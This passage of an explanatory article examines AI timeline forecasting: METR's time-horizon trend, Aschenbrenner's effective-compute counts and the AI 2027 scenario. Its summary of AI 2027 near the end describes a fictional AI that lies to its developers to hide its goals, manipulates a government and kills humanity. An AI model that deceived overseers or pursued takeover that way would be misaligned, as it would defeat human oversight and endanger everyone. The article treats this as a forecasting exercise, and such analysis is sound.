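# Dating the arrival of advanced AI from a trend line, and putting percentages on imagined futures

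## What trend lines, scenarios and probability forecasts claim

AI forecasters try to work out when AI systems will reach a given level of ability and what will happen once they do. A common method is trend extrapolation, in which the forecaster plots a measure of past progress, usually the computing power used in training or performance on a test, and extends the trend into the future. The forecast date is when the line reaches a threshold, the value that the forecaster equates with human-level or superhuman AI. Some forecasters then write a scenario, a connected story of how events might unfold around such dates, and some attach percentages to the dates or events.

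Forecasts of advanced AI are often about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Much of the recent argument has been about three works.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. In its opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he extended trends in computing power and algorithms and concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

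The best-known graph comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025), a paper from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. The paper rates AI models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can manage. That time had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario, with dates, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon surpasses people at everything. It has two endings, and in the one Kokotajlo and colleagues thought more likely, nearly everyone is dead by 2030.

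### Why steady doubling looks straight

Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every seven months. On an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the early values lie squashed along the bottom and the later ones shoot upward. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two minutes is as tall as the step from eight hours to sixteen. Every doubling then lifts the line by the same height, and every doubling takes the same time, which makes the line straight. In symbols, if the quantity starts at $x_0$ and has doubling time $d$, then after time $t$

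$$x(t) = x_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}, \qquad \log x(t) = \log x_0 + \frac{\log 2}{d}\,t.$$

The second equation describes a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes it steeper.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or a little over three doublings. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year and tenfold in about 23 months. On a logarithmic axis, a change in growth rate is easy to spot because the line bends. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, points to such a bend in METR's data in 2024, after which the doubling time looks more like three and a half months. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 analysis, describes the same change as growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since.

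The vertical axis of Aschenbrenner's graph shows a different quantity, effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method trains an equally good model with a tenth of the computation, it counts as a tenfold increase in effective compute. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from Redwood Research, quotes researchers at Epoch AI, who define a gain in effective compute as the increase in scale that would have produced the same performance without the innovation.

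Aschenbrenner put the growth of physical computation at about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, and the gains from algorithms at another half. Together, the two trends increase "effective compute" tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. He projected about 100,000-fold for the four years after GPT-4, which requires somewhat faster growth than those round rates. Effective compute cannot be measured directly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, notes that it needs a separate measure of ability to determine when two models are equally good.

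### What a point on METR's graph stands for

An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of tasks. Models fail most of them at first and pass most of them a few years later, and then researchers need a harder benchmark. David Rein, a co-author of METR's paper, said in the AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the team wanted a single vertical axis on which models from 2019 and 2025 could both appear. They chose human working time as the measure for that axis.

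A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. One of METR's tasks is to write a short program that converts data files from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. It takes a skilled person 56 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models when METR's paper came out, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes, so METR would have given it about even odds on a task of this length.

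Each point on the graph is one model, with its release date on the horizontal axis and its time horizon on the vertical axis. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. The same method at 80% reliability gives horizons roughly a fifth as long, with a similar trend.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which the organisation publishes new measurements, stresses this and notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and three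 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times belong to skilled people who are new to the project, not to someone who has worked on it for years, and the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

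### A trend, a projection, a probability and a story

"The line reaches a month in 2029" and "there is a 50% chance by 2029" are different claims, though they sound alike, and a person can accept one and reject the other. This section distinguishes four kinds of statement.

A measured trend describes the past. METR's finding that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 may be wrong because METR measured badly, but events in 2029 can't refute it.

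A conditional projection states what will happen if the trend holds. For the time horizon to grow from 50 minutes to a working month of 167 hours, it must increase by a factor of 200. That is 7.6 doublings, which take about 53 months at seven months each. Counting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025, the horizon would reach a month in the summer of 2029. Kwa and colleagues, allowing for uncertainty in the measurements and the slope, gave a range from late 2028 to early 2031. They added the condition that the results carry over to real software work. Neither condition comes with a probability, so the projection alone is not enough to determine how likely a month-long horizon is by 2031.

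A probability distribution supplies those odds, and it has to include the chance that the trend bends or breaks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how the step works. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, did not simply adopt that number. She set her median at 24 hours, because recent progress might have been faster than the long-run rate, and put one chance in five on less than about 15 hours and one in five on more than about 40. (By March she thought the whole forecast much too low, hence the title.)

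Cotra fixed the date and spread her probability over levels of ability, whereas forecasters of AGI usually fix the ability and spread the probability over dates. Their forecasts can still be conditional. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) state in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A 50% chance by a given year therefore applies only if no government or company deliberately slows development, and the unconditional chance would be lower.

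A scenario describes a single possible course of events. In Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, coding agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes the human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Nobody on the team thought events would go exactly like this. Eli Lifland, Alexander's co-author, says in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they aimed for the most plausible story they could tell at that level of detail. They tried to write what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as the overall timing and whether the AIs share human goals, then filled in details they knew were improbable. Lifland recalls that the particular goals the AIs end up with in the story had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance.

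A realistic scenario has to include some surprises, not just the most likely event at each step, as Lifland explains with an example. Suppose that each month there is a 3% chance of something very strange. A writer who picks the most likely outcome every month will never include a strange event, yet the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. However, any particular surprise the writer includes will probably be wrong.

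### The most likely year and the middle year

A distribution over dates has more than one "central" year. The mode is the most likely date, while the median is the date with half the probability on each side. They differ when the distribution is skewed to the right, with a long tail of late dates. Forecasts of AGI usually have this shape because the event cannot happen before today but could take many decades. Here is an invented forecast from the start of 2025.

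| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% |
| 2026 | 9% | 12% |
| 2027 | 18% | 30% |
| 2028 | 13% | 43% |
| 2029 | 8% | 51% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 49%, spread thinly | |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving it only an 18% chance, and giving a 70% chance that the event will come later or never.

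Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone can be heavily skewed toward later dates. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The 50% date is five years after the 10% date and more than fifty years before the 90% date.

*AI 2027* took its title from a mode, the single year judged most likely. When it appeared, the median forecast for AGI was 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, its lead author, and 2031 for Lifland. In January 2026, newspapers including the Guardian and the Independent reported that the forecast had slipped. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the newspapers had compared the old mode with the output of a new model that ran on median settings. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028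 to December 2030, but measuring from the 2027 mode overstates the delay by about a year.

The usual standard for judging probability forecasts is calibration, the agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 200 separate events and about 140 happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level; if only 100 happen, the forecaster was overconfident. Calibration is a property of many forecasts. To grade forecasts one by one, forecasters use a scoring rule, a formula that turns each probability and its outcome into points. The arrival of AGI is one event, so its outcome alone cannot show that a forecaster's 70% was the right number.

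### Which event is being dated

"AGI" is too loosely defined to put a date on, and the AI Futures Project has mostly replaced it with narrower milestones. A leading AI company has an Automated Coder (AC) when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model defines an AC more exactly as an AI that, working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, gets as much coding done as the company's human coders would without AI. The original *AI 2027* forecast used a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman coder", so dates for the two are not interchangeable.

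A company with an Automated Coder might still need people to decide which experiments are worth running and what to learn from them, a skill the group calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) removes that need as well. A company with a SAR would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027, again assuming that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development.

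Neither milestone appears on METR's graph. To get a date from the graph, a forecaster has to choose the time horizon at which an AI would count as an Automated Coder, and the AI Futures Project is unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough.

People who have studied the same graphs closely draw different conclusions. Aschenbrenner argues that the trend lines have continued through years of confident doubt and that it is sensible to trust them. The AI Futures Project also starts from trends, but it feeds them into a model with adjustable assumptions and corrects the output by judgement. It defends both percentages and detailed stories as ways of making its views open to challenge. METR publishes the trend and treats its extension as conditional. The Substack writer Titotal has criticised the model behind the dates in *AI 2027*. Zvi, though sympathetic to the scenario, rated the critique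 as high quality in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. Other sceptics accept the line as a record of progress on METR's tasks but doubt that those tasks measure what the date depends on. Some reject the percentages altogether, because an event without precedent has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases whose frequencies could guide the number.

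## The case for reading a date off a trend line

Extrapolators point out that anyone can check their working. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) used little more than public estimates and addition. He counted the orders of magnitude of effective compute separating OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) from its GPT-4 (2023), estimated how many more the next four years would bring, and asked what a second jump of that size would produce.

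### Counting from GPT-2 to GPT-4

The count starts with physical computation. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of AI models, estimated that OpenAI used about $4 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train GPT-2, $3 \times 10^{23}$ for GPT-3 and between $8 \times 10^{24}$ and $4 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4. Aschenbrenner puts the total increase at 3,000- to 10,000-fold, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. Most of the growth came from companies spending far more on each model, and little came from better chips. Even in its best years, Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, brought only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude in a decade.

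Progress in algorithms is harder to measure, because the leading companies no longer publish their efficiency gains. The best record is for image recognition. The computation needed to reach a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, fell by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. At that rate, four years would bring a gain of 2 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner allowed for as little as 1, because new methods had only about two years to accumulate. GPT-3 was mostly a larger GPT-2, and OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training run in 2022.

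Adding the two gives 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

His third ingredient is what he calls "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a trained model use abilities it already has. Early language models had to answer a maths problem with the first thing that came out. Letting them write out the steps, known as chain-of-thought prompting, improved their maths and reasoning more than a tenfold increase in effective compute would. Raters liked a small model trained on human ratings as much as a model more than 100 times its size without that training. METR's tests gave a cleaner comparison because the underlying model stayed the same. On a set of tasks for AI agents, the raw GPT-4 model scored 5%, the version OpenAI released scored 20%, and later versions with better training, tools and supporting software scored nearly 40%.

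These gains vary so much from task to task that Aschenbrenner left them off his graph, though he thought they were about as large as the gains from computation. The table gives his estimates in orders of magnitude.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
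| Unhobbling (no number) | from raw model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The best guess of 5 orders of magnitude assumes that 3 come from computation, which would take a training cluster costing more than $100 billion. Aschenbrenner thought 2 orders of magnitude of computation very likely, and those would need a cluster costing only tens of billions. But the total would then be 4, making the second jump smaller than the low estimate of the first.

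### From a quantity of computation to a kind of worker

To get from these inputs to AGI, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to a child in elementary school, and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. GPT-2 could string together a few plausible sentences, which would be impressive at that age. He reasoned that if 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, about 5 more should produce models that outperform people with PhDs.

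Unhobbling would then turn the clever chatbot into an employee. He thought this needed three advances: a way to give the model the background that a new hire picks up in the first month, the ability to use a computer as a person does, and much longer thinking. He measured thinking in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assumed that people think at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could manage in a chain of thought were equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens would be equivalent to several months.

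That is a gap of four orders of magnitude. In an experiment with the board game Hex, a program that used 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation while playing did as well as one that used about 1 order of magnitude more in training. If the same ratio held for language models, closing the gap would substitute for about three orders of magnitude of training computation, which is very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Kwa and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models soon started to use more computation while answering.

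Aschenbrenner called the result a "drop-in remote worker". It would join a company, read its documents, talk to colleagues, and spend weeks finishing a project on its own. He defined AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he expected such systems to speed up AI research.

This step is the weakest part of the argument. The school grades are an impression, unlike the growth in computation, which is estimated from data. Aschenbrenner himself calls comparisons between AI and human intelligence "difficult and flawed". Some test results do support the grades. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems for high-schoolers, rose from about 5% in 2021 to over 90% three years later, and GPT-4 beat most high-schoolers on standard exams. But three points on an informal scale cannot show where the next one will fall, and passing exams is a small part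 of a researcher's job.

Aschenbrenner has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the school grades. Even if nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, he now thinks it is reasonable to favour the present decade, because the uncertainty is about orders of magnitude, and the world is getting through those at a very uneven pace. He used to think that this uncertainty should spread the probability thinly over many decades, and that favouring the present one was a fallacy.

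As an illustration, suppose AGI needs between 0 and 20 orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-4, with every value equally likely. Gaining 5 orders of magnitude in four years would cover a quarter of that range, so the chance of reaching AGI in those years would be 25%. At the pace of Moore's law, the same four years would cover about half an order of magnitude, and the chance would be 2% or 3%. A different range would change these percentages, but fast growth in inputs would still concentrate probability on the years of fast growth, as long as more effective compute can deliver AGI.

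### METR's extrapolation to a month of work

METR's graph has performance on its vertical axis, so a forecaster who uses it does not have to convert computation into ability, but must still choose a threshold. Kwa and colleagues chose a working month for two reasons. First, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to beat most knowledgeable people who had a month for a task would exceed human performance at writing large software applications, founding companies and making new scientific discoveries. Second, new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job's background as they do. Kwa and colleagues added that a month-long horizon on METR's software and research tasks would be a lesser achievement than the one Ngo described.

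The slope of their line corresponds to a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249.

They trusted this slope more than the horizon of any one model. If the tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's measured horizon is too long, which raises the whole line without changing its slope. The slope also matters more for a distant date. Their example starts from o1, whose 39-minute horizon was about eight doublings short of a month. At 218 days per doubling, those take 4.8 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the date would slip by another 4.8 years, but if o1's true horizon were half as long, it would slip by only 0.6 years. Even a tenfold error in the horizon would move the date by only about two years.

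Kwa and colleagues tested how far the date could move by randomly altering their data 10,000 times for each source of error. They resampled the tasks, the attempts and the models, and added noise to the human times. The central estimate was late 2029. They also tried the steeper slope of 2024 and 2025 alone, which put half the probability in 2027 and early 2028, but they had much less confidence in that slope because it rested on six models.

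The best evidence that the line is more than a lucky fit is that it came close to matching data it was not fitted to. The team's first data covered only models from 2023 and 2024, whose horizons doubled about every six months. Models from 2024 alone had a doubling time of about three months, and the team decided that data so sensitive to the starting year could not support a forecast. They therefore wrote 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is most likely to contain a password. These were easy enough to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. The line fitted to the newer models on the longer tasks had a doubling time of 191 days, and when the team extended it back to 2019, it came close to the older models' results.

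Kwa and colleagues said that most of their uncertainty lies outside the range they calculated, because real work may differ from their tasks and the growth rate may change. They named three things that could change the rate. Training models to act as agents might keep raising it, or might be a one-time gain. Limits on computing power would probably slow growth somewhat. AI would speed growth by taking over part of AI research, which they expected to happen on a substantial scale once horizons reached tens of hours.

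### How the slope has changed since

Every later estimate of the doubling time for recent models has been shorter than 212 days. In August 2025 the LessWrong writer ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, re-estimated 14 models on 228 tasks, up from 170, and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

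| METR's estimate published in | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | recent frontier models | about 110 days (3.6 months) |

Part of the change comes from the tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. The new tasks made the line steeper by lowering the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the choice of tasks can't explain all of the change, because the doubling time also falls on the old tasks, from 196 days over the full period to 165 since 2023 and 109 since 2024. Progress on METR's tasks therefore did speed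 up.

An outside check in late November 2026 also supports the slope. METR treats the human time for each task as an exact number, though it often comes from a few attempts or an informed guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included that uncertainty throughout the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two skilled people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

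Anyone extrapolating a trend still has to decide how many years of data to use. A longer window includes more models and reduces noise, but a shorter one is more relevant if something changed, as the arrival of reasoning models and agent training suggests. Short windows can mislead badly, though. For 2024 alone, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about three months, while ryan_greenblatt got about six.

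### Working out the date

Once the forecaster has a slope, a starting point and a threshold, the rest is one line of arithmetic:

$$\text{date} = \text{start} + \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

The logarithm counts how many doublings remain. If the threshold is eight times the current horizon, for example, three doublings remain.

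METR added Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to its graph in February 2026 and first estimated its 50% horizon at about 14.5 hours. METR then found a mistake in its statistical model, and correcting it shortened the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours.

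A working month of 167 hours is 13.9 times as long as 12 hours, or 3.8 doublings. Those doublings would take 15 months if each took four months, and 27 months if each took seven. A working year of about 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours.

| Threshold | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 14 months: April 2027 | 15 months: May 2027 | 27 months: May 2028 |
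| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 27 months: May 2028 | 30 months: August 2028 | 52 months: June 2030 |

May 2028 appears twice, once for a month of work at the slow rate and once for a year of work at the fast rate. Two forecasters could therefore agree on that date while disagreeing about both the rate and the amount of work.

The table treats 12 hours as exact, but the measurement is very uncertain. Aigazine reported that when METR first published its 14.5-hour estimate, the 95% confidence interval ran from six hours to nearly 98. Starting from six hours, a working month is 4.8 doublings away and, at four months per doubling, would be reached in September 2027. Starting from 98 hours, it is less than one doubling away and would be reached in May 2026. So even if the forecaster knows the slope and the threshold perfectly, the uncertain starting point moves the date by 16 months, or by 28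 months if each doubling takes seven. One of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

The slope mattered more than the starting level for o1 because o1 was still eight doublings from the threshold. An error in the doubling time counts once for every doubling that remains, while an error in the starting horizon counts only once. As the line gets closer to the threshold, the slope matters less and the quality of the latest measurement matters more. But the latest models are also the hardest to measure. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

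A later result provides a small test of the worked example. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would reach 40 hours (a working week) in September 2026 if it doubled every four months, and in February 2027 if it doubled every seven. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week by METR's November update. This favours the faster rate, though METR had added longer tasks in between. Starting again from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a month in the summer of 2027 and a year in the summer of 2028. In March 2025, METR's central estimate for the month-long horizon was late 2029.

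### Why trust a straight line?

Extrapolators prefer trend lines to the judgment of people who understand how AI systems work, because they say such people have predicted progress badly. In August 2021 professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do on the MATH test by the following June, and the actual score, about 50%, was far above the top of their range. The researchers who built the test had doubted that simply using larger models would ever be practical, and many in the field expected less progress than the forecasters did. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exam before 2029, but GPT-4 got one two months later.

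Aschenbrenner picked these examples to make his point, so they aren't a fair sample of expert opinion. They also show less than he suggests, because intuition's failure on MATH doesn't mean a trend line would have succeeded. The test was new in 2021, so there was hardly any trend to extend.

A stronger reason is that a trend line leaves less room for wishful or fearful thinking. The date formula has three inputs. A forecaster who wants an early date has to change one of them openly, and a critic can change it back. An intuitive forecast has no such inputs to inspect. The forecaster still has considerable freedom, since the defensible choices in the table above give dates from April 2027 to June 2030.

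A trend line can also be steady when the events behind it are not. Aschenbrenner remarks that individual discoveries in AI seem random while their long-run sum is predictable, and there is a statistical reason for this. Suppose a year's progress in algorithms comes from 20 independent projects, each with an even chance of adding 0.05 of an order of magnitude. The expected gain is half an order of magnitude, and in about three years out of four the actual gain is between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone extending this line doesn't need to know which projects will work. If progress instead depended on a single project with an even chance of adding a full order of magnitude, the expected gain would be the same, but each year's actual gain would be either a full order of magnitude or nothing.

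The averaging only helps if the projects fail independently. If they all rely on the same money, chips or data, a shortage will set them all back at once. Aschenbrenner took the risk of a data shortage seriously. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public archive of the web held about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Developers can reuse text, but the benefit falls away after about 16 repetitions. He guessed that the companies would get around the shortage, but acknowledged "a very real chance" that progress would stall.

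Good data on a trend's rise also give a forecaster almost no information about where the rise will end. METR says it fits an exponential because that matches the 2019 to 2025 data much better than a straight line on an ordinary axis or a curve that shoots up to infinity. It rejects the S-shaped curve, which levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, and METR adds that when fitting an S-curve, small changes in the data would put the ceiling in very different places.

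Moore's law is the favourite precedent, and it did hold. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and one of its largest had about 2.3 billion in 2010. That is a millionfold increase, or 20 doublings at just under two years each. Engineers replaced one manufacturing technique after another along the way, which fits the averaging argument. However, Moore's law predicted only the number of transistors. Someone following the trend in 1975 could have said roughly how many a chip would hold in 2005, but could not have used it to date the arrival of the smartphone. AI forecasters who go from effective compute to a date for AGI are attempting that further step.

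The growth of computation used in AI training is a less reassuring precedent. Amodei and Hernandez found that it had doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Later work cited by Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at 6 to 10 months. Extending the 3.4-month trend for five years from 2018 would have predicted an increase of about 200,000-fold. At the slower rates, the increase would be between 64-fold and about 1,000-fold, so the forecast would have been at least 200 times too high.

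This trend may never have strictly broken. Aschenbrenner's figure of half an order of magnitude a year, a doubling about every seven months, covers the previous decade and a half, including the years that Amodei and Hernandez studied. Their steep slope may have come from the systems and years they chose. Either way, the result would have been the same for anyone who had relied on it. Six years of rapid doubling were too few to establish the long-run rate, and METR's January 2026 estimates rest on shorter periods, with about three years of models behind the 131-day figure and about two behind the 89-day figure.

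The two precedents differ in what each doubling cost. A chip with twice the transistors did not cost twice as much, so the doubling could go on for decades. Training runs grew mainly because companies spent more on them, and no company can keep multiplying its budget by ten. Time horizons fall in between, since better algorithms can lengthen them without a larger budget. Kwa and colleagues expect that limits on computation would slow the growth of time horizons, and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset the slowdown.

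Aschenbrenner expects his own trend line to flatten after the early 2030s, with progress several times slower. He argues that by the end of the decade the largest training clusters will cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion, close to the most that companies or whole economies can afford. He also expects that chip designers will have used up the large gains from specialising chips for AI, and that most of the talented people who could work on algorithms will already be doing so. If AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, he thinks it might be a long way off. So his argument supports reading a date in 2027 or 2029 off the line, but not 2038.

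## The case for writing the future as a dated scenario

Even a perfect trend line gives only the date on which some measure reaches a threshold. It leaves out what companies, governments and the AI systems themselves would do before and after that date. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* because very few people had tried to describe a plausible path through the development of superintelligence. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy". In a note to the scenario, the AI Futures Project says it was not recommending this future or trying to bring it about, and hopes it will not come true.

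### How the authors wrote *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the events of AI 2027, and Scott Alexander rewrote them in a livelier style. They first wrote the period from the present to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. Kokotajlo had used the same method in 2021, when he argued that most authors choose an ending and arrange the events to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future.

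Each period starts from the events of the previous one, so the chapters on 2027 are guesses about what would follow if 2026 went as written. They become harder to grade if the real 2026 turns out differently.

AI 2027 draws on trend extrapolation (including a numerical model of when AI would automate coding), comments from over 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, which are war games played by talking through decisions. Each game takes four hours, has 8 to 14 players, and starts in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project chose that moment because it was the last one in the scenario that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". In some games the governments did almost nothing and the leading company took control. The AI sometimes followed human intentions and sometimes didn't. There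 were always cyberattacks, sometimes an invasion of Taiwan, and in a few games a world war. The games were a source of ideas about what might happen, but such varied results give little support to any one ending.

The authors wrote the catastrophic ending first. They then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises and found it harder, because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. So their statement that they weren't aiming for any particular ending applies only to the catastrophic ending.

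In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds the world's biggest data centres in late 2025 and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 its algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. China starts to pool its AI research in mid-2026 and steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. OpenBrain automates coding that spring, then the rest of AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Along the way its researchers discover that their AI has been lying about work that could expose its real goals. The news leaks, and a few executives and officials have to decide whether to carry on. If they do, the AI persuades the government to use it everywhere, oversees the building of a robot workforce, and then wipes people out with a biological weapon. If they slow down, they go back to a weaker model, bring in outside researchers,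 and switch to a design whose reasoning people can read. They end up with a superintelligence that obeys a small committee, which mostly uses its power well.

### Why write it all down?

The first reason to write a dated scenario is that vague claims can't be checked. "AI agents will improve but remain unreliable" would fit almost anything that happened in 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that by mid-2025 agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. An existing agent scored 38% on it, and a typical person about 70%. They also forecast that AI companies' revenue would triple during 2025 and that annual spending on data centres would double to $400 billion. Anyone can compare these figures with what happened. But they cover the more ordinary parts of the story, and a correct revenue forecast would be weak evidence about which goals a superintelligence would have.

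The team also offered its critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have substantially changed the scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Rival scenarios are particularly useful because every detailed forecast gets many things wrong, and a reader needs another forecast to know whether the errors are large. Kokotajlo made this point more combatively in 2021. He wrote that if his story diverged from reality, anyone who held that against his judgment should produce their own story from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair challenge to people who were confident of a different future, but it has less force against someone who thinks nobody can forecast in such detail and so had no reason to write a scenario.

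Writing out the steps can also change the writer's mind. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo said that a possibility he had dismissed as crazy may look reasonable once he sees that each step makes sense, while another may have plot holes he can't fix. Writing also raises questions he wouldn't otherwise have asked. For the 2021 story, for example, he had to decide what chatbots would say about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would first train them to deny having any, and that the market would then push for more interesting answers. He now considers this partly right.

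But the method only catches mistakes the writer thinks to look for. Kokotajlo's story for 2026 had AI assistants that played video games with their users. He told Collier he should have done more rough sums on the business side, because having an AI process the images is very expensive and the feature would bring in little extra revenue.

Third, abstract terms hide disagreements. Two people may both expect a "fast takeoff", meaning a quick rise from human-level AI to something far more capable, while one imagines it taking a few weeks and the other several years. If each writes a dated scenario, they can see where they differ.

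The dates also let observers compare the scenario with events as they happen. If real agents reach the scenario's early-2026 level only at the end of 2026, observers can tell that progress is behind the scenario, and by roughly how much, long before anyone knows whether the ending was right.

AI 2027 describes its own task as impossible, comparing it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. It argues that the attempt is still worthwhile, just as it is for the US military to game out a conflict over Taiwan. The comparison supports thinking a crisis through in detail but not aiming for predictive accuracy, because military planners can learn from a war game without believing that the war will go that way.

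### The precedent from 2021

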